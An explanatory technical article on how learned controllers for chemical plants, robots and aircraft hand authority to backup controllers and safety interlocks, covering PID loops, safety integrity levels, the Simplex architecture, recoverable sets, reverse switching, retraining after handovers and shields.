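# Training learned controllers to hand authority back to conventional safety interlocks

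## What are the learned controller, the backup controller and the interlock?

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and sends commands back to it. The plant might be a chemical reactor, a robot or a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that holds fusion plasma in magnetic fields). For most of the history of automatic control, people worked out the rule that turns measurements into commands. In a learned controller, machine learning fits that rule, often as a neural network, from recorded data or practice in a simulator.

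Operators rarely rely on such a controller alone to run equipment that can burn, burst or fall. They usually add a backup controller, which is simpler and better understood, and can hold the plant within its limits or bring it to a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the plant can stay without causing harm, such as stopped, drained or de-energised. An interlock backs up both controllers. It is an independent device or circuit that forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. A handover is any transfer of command from the learned controller to the backup controller or the interlock. A handover that also ends the task, for instance with a controlled shutdown, is an abort.

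### Feedback and the PID loop

Picture a water tank with a heater, a thermometer and a target of 70 °C. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the target and computes a heater setting from the difference, the error e. The heater changes the temperature, the thermometer picks up the change, and the cycle repeats. The usual formula for the setting is the proportional–integral–derivative rule, or PID:

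u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here u is the command, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. The proportional term heats the tank harder the colder it is. Alone, it leaves the tank slightly too cold, because at exactly 70 °C the error is zero, the heater switches off, and the tank loses heat to the room. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström describe the early fix, a constant that someone adjusted by hand. The integral term makes the same adjustment automatically, because it grows as long as the tank is too cold. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. PID is old, but according to *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), it is still the main way to regulate chemical plants.

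The formula leaves out some details that matter when one controller takes over from another. A heater cannot exceed full power, but the integral term can keep growing while the heater is at that limit, which then keeps it on too long. *PID Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, LTH, lists this "integrator windup" and switches between modes among the things a working PID controller has to handle. A controller that takes over with a stale integral term will jolt the plant. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a chemical plant with eight PID loops that omit the derivative term. They avoid the jolt by resetting the integral at the moment of the switch so that the first automatic command equals the last manual one. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and a backup controller needs it as much as any other controller.

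### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. This controller is called the policy, a function that maps the plant's state (its temperatures, flows and so on at one moment) to an action (the command). Each action earns a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, and over many episodes the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

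*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reactor whose state is a temperature and a concentration. High coolant flow lowers the temperature from medium to low 90% of the time; otherwise, a disturbance leaves it unchanged. The controller receives a negative reward for distance from the target and for wasted energy. Because the outcome is uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions won't work, and the policy has to supply an action for every state the reactor might reach. The survey also reports that many applications keep the PID loop and use reinforcement learning to tune it or to choose its targets.

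In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) studied a learned controller on the hot-water heating network of a research factory, where two gas engines, a boiler and a heat store feed a buffer tank. Every 180 seconds, the controller picks one of three settings for each of the four machines. The reward subtracts the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance, and penalties for missed temperatures and frequent switching. They trained the controller in a simulator, seven simulated days at a time.

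Training happens in simulators because early policies perform badly and could damage real equipment. Modern simulators can also run thousands of robots at once, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. The drawback is the reality gap, which they define as the difference between the simulated plant and the real one in dynamics, sensing and actuation. They distinguish this from the performance gap, the difference in total reward when the same policy runs in both. The performance gap can be small despite a large reality gap if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors, but a policy that has learned to exploit those errors does badly on the real plant and may be dangerous there.

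Over 90 simulated days on the heating network, the learned controller beat the factory's existing rules, with energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 and a slightly smaller temperature shortfall (0.9 °C against 1.1). Over three days on the real network it did worse than the rules, with energy at 8.6 cents against 8.3 and a shortfall of 3.5 °C against 1.1. The simulator was fairly accurate, coming within 6 per cent of measured electrical energy and 5 per cent of measured gas in a two-day check. Three days with different starting temperatures are too few to settle the difference in cost, but chance is a less likely explanation for a shortfall three times that of the rules.

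### Layers of protection

A hazardous plant does not rely on one controller, learned or otherwise. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes process control, alarms and protection. The acetone plant simulated by Vyas and Mercangöz, which has a reactor and a distillation column, shows how these are layered around a single temperature.

In normal running a PI loop, the regulating controller, holds the reactor near 336 K (about 63 °C). A supervisor, human or software, may change the target, but only between 325 and 340 K. That restricts the request and does not guarantee that the temperature itself will stay in bounds. Alarms are there to warn the operator before the protective limits. At 348 K an interlock stops the heating and starts emergency cooling, whatever the loop or the supervisor commands. It stays tripped until the reactor has cooled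 below 345 K and an explicit request resets it. HSE likewise advises against trips that reset themselves without good justification. (HSE keeps the word "interlock" for devices that block a dangerous command in advance; Vyas and Mercangöz use it for the trip itself, as engineers often do.)

This interlock is one of eleven in the plant's safety instrumented system, the sensors, logic and valves or switches used only for protection. The next layer of protection is mechanical devices such as a pressure relief valve, which the pressure pushes open without a computer.

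The protective layers need their own sensors, logic and actuators, because the failure of a shared part can disable two layers at once. In one simulated fault, the control system's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low. A controller that held the reading at its normal 3.0 bar would hold the actual pressure at 4.2 bar, and the reading would show no sign of a problem. The interlock uses a separate measurement and acts at 4.0 bar. Separate logic prevents a crash or programming error in the control computer from also disabling the interlock.

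Actuators deserve more attention than they get, because HSE describes them as often the most unreliable part of the chain. In the simulated plant, an interlock can correctly command the hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault holds the valve at 20 per cent. A separately driven blowdown valve gives the gas another way out. HSE recommends actuators that move to the safe position by themselves when power or signal fails, for example with a spring.

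A shutdown loses production and makes the plant stop and restart, which is when process-safety incidents concentrate, as *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) notes. A backup controller is useful in practice because it can often keep the plant running where an interlock would stop it. Engineers therefore count handovers or shutdowns that the plant did not need, called spurious trips, as failures.

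### How reliable is an interlock?

The standard measure is the probability of failure on demand: the chance that a protective function does nothing useful on the occasion when the plant needs it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels by this number. For functions in frequent or continuous use it counts dangerous failures per hour instead. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give these bands:

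| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A level 2 interlock must therefore fail less than once in 100 demands. For comparison, HSE assumes that a human operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in ten. The failure limits for each level mostly describe random hardware failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain, so each level also includes rules meant to prevent programming errors and mistakes in the specification.

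The quality of the controller still matters when there is an interlock behind it. If the interlock fails once in 100 demands and the controller lets the plant overheat once in ten years, an overheating that nothing stops happens about once in 1,000 years. With a learned controller that overheats the plant every year, the same interlock leaves one about every 100 years. HSE therefore treats failure of the control system as a cause of the hazard, and does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in eleven years of running, for an ordinary control system. Its guidance, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, describes direct process control by a learning system as "novel" and in need of its own risk assessment.

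### Four ways for control to change hands

The buffer tank on the factory's heating network already has one kind of handover, in which a separate piece of logic monitors the plant and switches to the backup controller. The learned controller's commands overwrite a set of conventional rules on an industrial computer. In production mode, if the water in the middle of the tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C, the computer restores those rules. The learned controller resumes when the temperature returns to that range.

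Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general form, runtime assurance, in which the monitor may watch the proposed command as well as the plant. The main controller can be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft dived; an automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a system does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. The monitor also has to switch while the plant is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can keep it within its limits. If a tank is at 84 °C with a boiler at full power, it may already be too late to switch.

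One of the other routes is handover by the clock. On the same tank, the factory might let the learned controller run only from six in the morning until six in the evening, when the rules take over whatever the temperature. This requires no judgement about safety and can be set for a time everyone has prepared for, but it does nothing about a fault that occurs at noon.

The policy can also be given a "hand over to the rules" action alongside its heating settings. The learned controller can then give up command itself, perhaps before the temperature has moved. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with a comparable option in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, so answering had a better expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 80 per cent. The weakness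 of this option on the tank is that the handover request comes from the same network whose commands are in doubt.

Finally, the tank can have a thermal cut-out, with a separate sensor and a relay that cuts power to the heating equipment at 95 °C and keeps it off until a person resets it. Cutting the power this way is handover by interlock trip. It works even if the learned controller, the monitor and the industrial computer have all failed, but it usually ends the task because nothing heats the water afterwards.

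### A command for every input

All four routes exist because a learned controller produces a command for any input, even one that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data or simulated conditions of its training. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so any set of numbers gives a result. A PID loop also produces a command for every input, but its formula shows that a hotter tank pushes the heater setting down, whether the tank is at 60 °C or 160 °C. With a network, we can be sure of that kind of response only where someone has tested or proved it.

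Across eight datasets of images and text, Kang and colleagues found that neural networks' outputs tend to move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is roughly the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. There were exceptions, such as inputs designed by an adversary. None of these networks controlled a plant, but a controller that behaved the same way might give something close to its average training command in unfamiliar conditions. Average heating would be the wrong command for a tank that is already too hot.

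In a control loop, errors can also compound, because each action helps determine the next state. A poor command can move the plant further from the training data, where the next command may be worse. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) argues that deploying a network trained offline is enough to shift the states it meets, because its own actions now shape them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) notes that an agent that cannot identify such a shift carries on acting. Even an ordinary change in the environment can degrade control. In a landing experiment in *Neural-ESO* (2026), a slope beside the landing zone, absent from training, made a conventional controller with a neural-network component oscillate much more and settle further from its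 target.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues for checking while the system runs, because designers cannot list every such condition beforehand. However, some faults produce readings that look normal. A thermometer that has slipped halfway out of its pocket might read 50 °C in a tank at 80 °C. The learned controller would keep heating, since 50 °C is an ordinary reading for a tank that needs heat, and a monitor that reads the same thermometer would find the temperature within limits. The water would go on warming until the cut-out, which has its own sensor, broke the circuit at 95 °C.

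## When must control change hands, and when may it return?

The thermal cut-out can wait until 95 °C because a water tank stops heating soon after the power goes off. Many plants keep moving towards the limit after a handover, so the handover has to come earlier. For example, in a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second raises the level by 2.5 cm every second. If the monitor takes 2 s to detect a high level, the level rises 5 cm in that time. The inlet valve then closes at a steady rate over 8 s, during which the flow averages half its starting value and adds another 10 cm. The handover must therefore come at least 15 cm below the limit.

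At half the inflow, 7.5 cm would be enough. A fixed trigger 15 cm down would take control away sooner than necessary at that flow, and a trigger 7.5 cm down would be too late at full flow. The right moment to hand over control depends on the whole state of the plant and on what the backup can do in that state.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for making this decision predates today's learned controllers. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories upgrade control software without stopping production. The usual safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but copies share the same bugs, and an upgrade on a minority of the computers is always outvoted.

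The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has verified with a backup controller simple enough to verify. A decision module determines which controller's commands reach the plant. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on its lower end), its developers invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software, and report that the bugs could not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

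Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program is safe to use if a verified checker confirms that its output is sorted, and a slow, verified program takes over when the check fails or time runs out. Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker check, which accepts even a poor command as long as the backup controller could still stabilise the plant afterwards.

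The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay where the secondary one can stabilise it. A learned controller can replace the advanced controller without any change to the design, because the decision module needs only its commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained networks.

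### Which states are recoverable?

A state is admissible if it breaks no limit at that moment, but an admissible state can still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is certain to.

A set of states is control-invariant if some control law can keep the plant in it forever within the actuators' limits. For a car driving toward a wall at speed v, with distance d remaining and maximum deceleration a, the largest such set without a collision is all states where d is at least v²/(2a).

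The recoverable set is usually smaller, because it depends on one particular backup controller. A backup that brakes at half strength needs twice the distance. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the set using the admissible set C and a smaller terminal set S₀, in which the backup controller can hold the plant indefinitely (for the car, standing still short of the wall). With φ(t, x) as the state t seconds after the backup controller takes over in state x, the recoverable set is

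R = { x in C : φ(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in S₀ }

T is the time allowed for recovery. Checking T seconds is enough for a permanent guarantee because the plant can stay in S₀ afterwards.

The monitor then switches to the backup controller if the learned command would put the plant's next state outside R. It has to check the next state because once the plant is outside R, it is too late to switch. If the plant starts in R, accepted commands keep it there, and whenever a command is rejected, the backup controller can still recover. The plant must also stay within its limits between checks.

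Delay shrinks the usable part of R, and does so quickly in an unstable plant. Suppose a deviation x₀ grows at a rate of 200 per second, as x₀e^(200t). During a 5 ms delay, it multiplies by e¹, or about 2.7. If the backup controller can correct deviations of up to 5 cm, the handover threshold can therefore be no higher than 1.8 cm. With a 10 ms delay, the factor is e², about 7.4, and the threshold falls to 0.7 cm. In the filling tank, by contrast, another 2 s of detection delay would add only 5 cm to the margin.

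Both calculations assume that the plant still behaves as its designers modelled it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the inlet valve became stiff and took 16 s to close, the tank would need a margin of 25 cm, and a decision module still using 15 cm would let the tank overfill.

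### Computing the recoverable set

For a braking car the set has a formula. For most plants it does not, and engineers approximate it in one of three ways.

The region in which the learned controller may keep control can be fixed in advance, usually with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target and falls whenever the backup controller is running. If every state with V below some value c is admissible, the backup controller can hold the plant inside that region. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a damped mass on a spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², and the region is V ≤ 1. Checking a state takes a few multiplications. However, the region is an ellipse inside a square, so it leaves out some recoverable states near the corners, where the decision module takes control away unnecessarily.

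A barrier certificate can describe a region with a less restrictive shape. It is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and that cannot fall from positive to negative while the backup controller is in command. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule from h automatically. They estimate its value one control period η ahead with a Taylor expansion,

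ĥ = h + η · dh/dt + (η²/2) · d²h/dt² + …

and subtract λ, the largest error the expansion can have. Control passes to the backup if ĥ − λ is zero or less, or if any variable is close enough to its operating bound to cross it within the period. Their proof treats this end-of-period value as a lower bound for the whole period, which does not follow if h dips and recovers in between. With short periods the gap is probably small.

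They tested the rule on a neural voltage controller in a simulated microgrid, a local power network that can run by itself. They report that the rule kept the voltage safe even when they attacked the neural network, and that it was not overly conservative. Finding h is the hard part, and one of their two methods works only when polynomials can describe the plant's dynamics.

**Real-time reachability** computes, during operation, every state the plant could reach given sensor error and disturbances, and checks that the whole set stays safe. It uses current conditions instead of the worst case over all conditions, but it takes computing time and accumulates error. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that boxes and other simple shapes cannot match the curved sets that nonlinear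 plants produce. Each step therefore has to overestimate the set a little, and the overestimates add up and cause unnecessary handovers.

**Simulating the backup trajectory.** Simulating one recovery from the state in question is often enough. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, for example, projects the path of its pull-up and takes over when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer. A single simulation takes little computation even for a complicated plant, but it covers only one possible future. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise and model errors. Computing a larger terminal set beforehand allows a shorter simulation, but for complicated plants a large set may be too hard to compute, and engineers have to rely more on the simulation.

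Kim and colleagues trace needless handovers to a more basic problem: these checks test the backup manoeuvre, not what the learned controller is about to do. For example, a robot may be steering around a box with a backup controller that can only brake in a straight line. Halfway through the turn, braking would make it hit the box, but continuing to steer would be safe. Model predictive shielding simulates the learned controller for one control period followed by the backup, predicts the collision and hands over control. Gatekeeper searches for the latest safe time to switch, so it can let the robot steer for another two seconds and brake once it is past the box. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the learned controller in charge wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where it does not. However, gatekeeper relies on a forecast of the learned controller's behaviour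 during those two seconds.

### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex needs a proof that the backup controller works, and such proofs are hard to obtain for nonlinear plants. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do without it. Their backup controller can be a neural network or a numerical optimiser, and it can be wrong. The plant's protection is a stored plan that the decision module has already checked. Each control step runs as follows:

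1. The learned controller outputs a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a sequence that begins with that command and then tries to bring the plant to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the plant would stay admissible throughout, and forever after if the last command were repeated, the new sequence replaces the stored one.
4. The plant receives the first command of the stored sequence.

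When the check fails or takes too long, the plant follows the rest of the previous plan. For a car, that plan might be to pull over and stop. The safety proof is by induction. The first stored plan is safe, only another safe plan can replace it, and after one step along a safe plan, the remainder is still safe. The proof requires a correct decision module and a model whose allowance for disturbances covers the real plant's behavior.

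A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, called transparency. The learned controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module always accepts it.

The first tests used simulated robots that start evenly spaced around a circle and have to reach the opposite side. Both controllers were optimisers deliberately cut short so that they would make mistakes. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected plans ten times, and all the robots still arrived. The closest pair came within 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance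 of 1.7. Allowing for sensor error or disturbances required computing reachability in real time, which took 1.5 to 2 ms for seven robots, well within the 300 ms control step.

In the F-16 study, the backup controller was a set of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft start around a circle and fly towards its far side. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the separation limit set at 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, there was a collision under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone turned the aircraft much further off course, keeping them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600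 feet under Black-Box Simplex.

A margin of half a foot was possible because the decision module checked its plans on the same model it was flying. Real aircraft would need a larger separation or a check that allows for uncertainty. Simulation speed may also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor handling fifteen would run at less than four times real time. It could look ahead about seven seconds in the two seconds between decisions.

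### Choosing among several backup controllers

A plant with several backup controllers can use whichever still works. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine escape manoeuvres. Such systems often wait until only one manoeuvre remains, then start it just before it is too late.

The recoverable sets of different backup controllers can be combined. *SafeSpace* (2026) considers backup controllers that each have a function hⱼ that is non-negative on controller j's safe set. The largest hⱼ at each state then describes the union of these sets, which is also control-invariant. This gives the learned controller a larger region to operate in without improving any of the backup controllers.

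Badly timed switches between backup controllers can make the plant unstable, even if each controller is stable alone. Each has a Lyapunov function that falls while it runs, but running one controller can raise the Lyapunov function of another. A dwell time, the minimum period a controller must stay in command, gives each one time to reduce the deviation before the next switch. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design backup controllers that run at different rates, so that a slower one can free processor time when the plant allows it. Each controller must recover the plant by a deadline from anywhere in the largest region the design method can certify. Adhikary and Dey permit only switches that preserve the required rate of recovery.

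Jäger and colleagues tested the idea on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. One of its two backup controllers drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. For each controller, about 100 minutes of computation before the drive produces recoverable regions for different ranges of path curvature. The decision module then uses only the regions for the curvature ahead. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control period.

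In simulation, having both backups available gave a modest benefit. The main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. With both backups, the main controller stayed in control until the robot was 0.44 m off the path on average, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower backup and 0.39 m with only the faster one. The robot never left the 1 m band, even though the decision module looked only one control period ahead.

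Looking one period ahead failed badly on the real robot. The table totals the circular-track trials across three curvatures and both backup controllers, used alone and together.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Times the robot left the 1 m band | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

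The equations behind the recoverable regions leave out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay. A longer look-ahead compensates by handing over earlier, but this margin was found by trial and has not been proved sufficient. All three violations at 0.5 s happened with both backup controllers available, when the robot switched straight to the faster one during a recovery, even though having both enlarges the recoverable set in theory. Each backup controller alone had no violations at that setting.

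They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot along an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. Apart from interventions at the start and end of the track, the network needed about one handover per run over three runs. None lasted longer than 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path.

### Handing control back

Backup controllers tend to be cautious or slow, so a plant that never returns to its learned controller loses the benefit of having one. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in early Simplex systems, the advanced controller stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. They and others have since worked on returning control automatically, which is called reverse switching.

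Returning control as soon as the learned controller's command passes the safety check again can cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the learned and backup controllers. The learned controller pushes the plant to the edge of the recoverable set, the backup controller pulls it just inside, and the learned controller pushes it back to the edge. The switching wears out valves and motors, and passengers feel every switch. If the check runs at every step and the model is right, chattering does not take the plant out of the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues and Damare and colleagues therefore treat the rule for returning control as a question of performance.

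The common remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for keeping it. Phan and colleagues use it on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, whose backup controller brakes it to a stop. At full speed, the rover needs 0.2 m to brake, 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between its sensors. The backup controller therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves room for five control steps at full speed.

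Other rules estimate how long the learned controller could run before another handover. For an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller for a short period and return control only if no new handover occurs in the simulation. Damare and colleagues avoid the simulation by requiring h ≥ mη|dh/dt|, so that h would take at least m control periods to reach zero at its present rate of change. The F-16's ground-collision system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain. For some plants, it may be better to have a person inspect the fault before control returns, since a plant can be back in a safe state while the cause of the handover is still there.

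Any change of controller can also jolt the plant unless the transfer is bumpless, meaning that the incoming controller's internal state is set so that its first output matches the outgoing controller's last. Suppose a learned controller has been heating a tank at 60 per cent power, the water is 5 °C too cold, and a PI loop with a proportional gain of 4 per cent per degree takes over. The proportional term will supply 20 per cent, so the integral term has to start at 40 per cent. If it started at zero, the heater would drop at once from 60 to 20 per cent.

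Matching the old command is right for a planned handover or a return, but it can be wrong in an emergency. If the learned controller is overheating the tank at full power, a backup controller that starts by matching that command will overheat the tank too, so a safety handover may need a sudden change in command.

A learned controller with memory, such as a network that carries information from one step to the next, also has an internal state, but there is usually no formula for setting it. The procedure that Sha and colleagues proposed in 1995 for software upgrades suits this case. The incoming controller receives live measurements and computes commands that do not reach the plant. It takes control once its output has settled.

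### Retraining after a handover

A network that regains control unchanged may make the same mistake again. In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the network while the backup controller is in charge. The network runs in shadow mode, computing commands without controlling the plant. At each step, a simulator predicts what its command would have done. A command that would have triggered a handover receives a large negative reward (−20,000 for the rover, against +10,000 for reaching the target), and reinforcement learning adjusts the network. They don't use the backup controller's commands as training examples, because the network might learn to imitate its caution.

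The rover must cross a field of twelve obstacles to reach a target. Of 10,000 runs, 456 led to a handover, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its safety layer from the same 1,000 starting points, ending a run if the handover condition was met.

| Retraining updates | Would have needed a handover | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
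| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the situations in which the network was failing. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results are little evidence of how the network would perform in a new obstacle field. The decision module is still needed because eight runs in 1,000 would still have required a handover, and each update produces a network that nobody has verified.

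The artificial pancreas doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes and should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Its backup controller can only switch off the pump, because insulin already given cannot be removed. The decision module therefore has to act while glucose is still in range, before an earlier dose lowers it further. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. Of 10,000 simulated runs, 250 led to a handover, all among the first 400. On 1,000 test runs, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. They attribute the improvement to 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 handovers if every step under the backup controller brings an update.

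The retraining and the handover test both relied on the same model of the patient. If a real patient responded more strongly to insulin than the model predicted, the network would learn from inaccurate predictions of insulin's effects, and the pump would switch off too late.

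## Can the safety layer correct a command without taking over?

A backup controller that takes over replaces everything the learned controller was doing, including what it was doing well. If a heating command is only slightly too high, the safety layer may only need to lower that command and can leave the learned controller in charge. Shields and safety filters both intervene this way. A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal safety specification, and it suits plants with a short list of possible actions, such as opening or closing a valve. A safety filter handles commands that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones, usually as little as possible.

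### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second whether it is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The learned controller is meant to save energy, and nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

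The safety rules come first. Engineers write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, the tank's rules are:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second line means a valve that closes at the next step must stay closed for the two steps after it. The third line is the same rule for opening.

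An algorithm turns the rules into an automaton, a finite diagram whose states record the past events that matter for the rules, such as the valve closing one second ago. The shield also needs an abstract model of the plant, which lists the levels that can follow from each level and valve position. This model leaves out the heater because no rule involves it. A shield can therefore stay small even when the learned controller is a large network with many inputs.

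Combining the automaton with the model gives a game of 602 states. In each turn, the environment picks any change in level that the model permits, and the system then picks a valve action. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The algorithm removes the states from which the environment can force a loss, leaving the winning region. This region resembles the recoverable set, except that any sequence of actions may keep the plant safe, not only the actions of one backup controller. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game in the winning region.

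For the tank, this means the valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since it would have to stay open for three seconds and up to 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks a rule as long as the plant behaves as modelled, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some plant that fits the model and everything observed so far could break a rule after that action. If the real plant does something the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the construction counts the game as won and allows every action, which is the opposite of what an engineer would want. A plant would need a separate check that hands over control when the model fails.

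### Before the choice or after it

A shield can sit on either side of the learned controller. Placed before it, the shield masks actions: it supplies the list of safe ones, and the controller chooses from that list. Placed after it, the shield lets a safe choice through and replaces an unsafe one. Masking requires a controller that can accept such a list, while replacement works with a finished controller that was built without any shield in mind. (The placement also affects what a controller learns if the shield is present during training.)

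A shield that replaces an unsafe action must choose which safe action to substitute. The basic version by Alshiekh and colleagues picks an arbitrary one. In a better version, the controller ranks its actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that instead checks the controller's plan several steps ahead. If the plan fails, the shield simulates how it and the controller would act together and uses the results to choose a safe action that still makes progress. In tests in grid worlds, which are simulated mazes of square cells, a short forecast was sometimes enough to find the best path.

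### Shields that accept some risk

When every action in a plant carries some danger, a rule that must never be broken can block them all. Probabilistic shields therefore allow an action if its risk is below a threshold. The risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking the action and then behaving as safely as possible. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that calculates and stores these risks before training. One example in the paper allows at most a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. The library removes much of the programming work, but someone still has to write the model of the plant.

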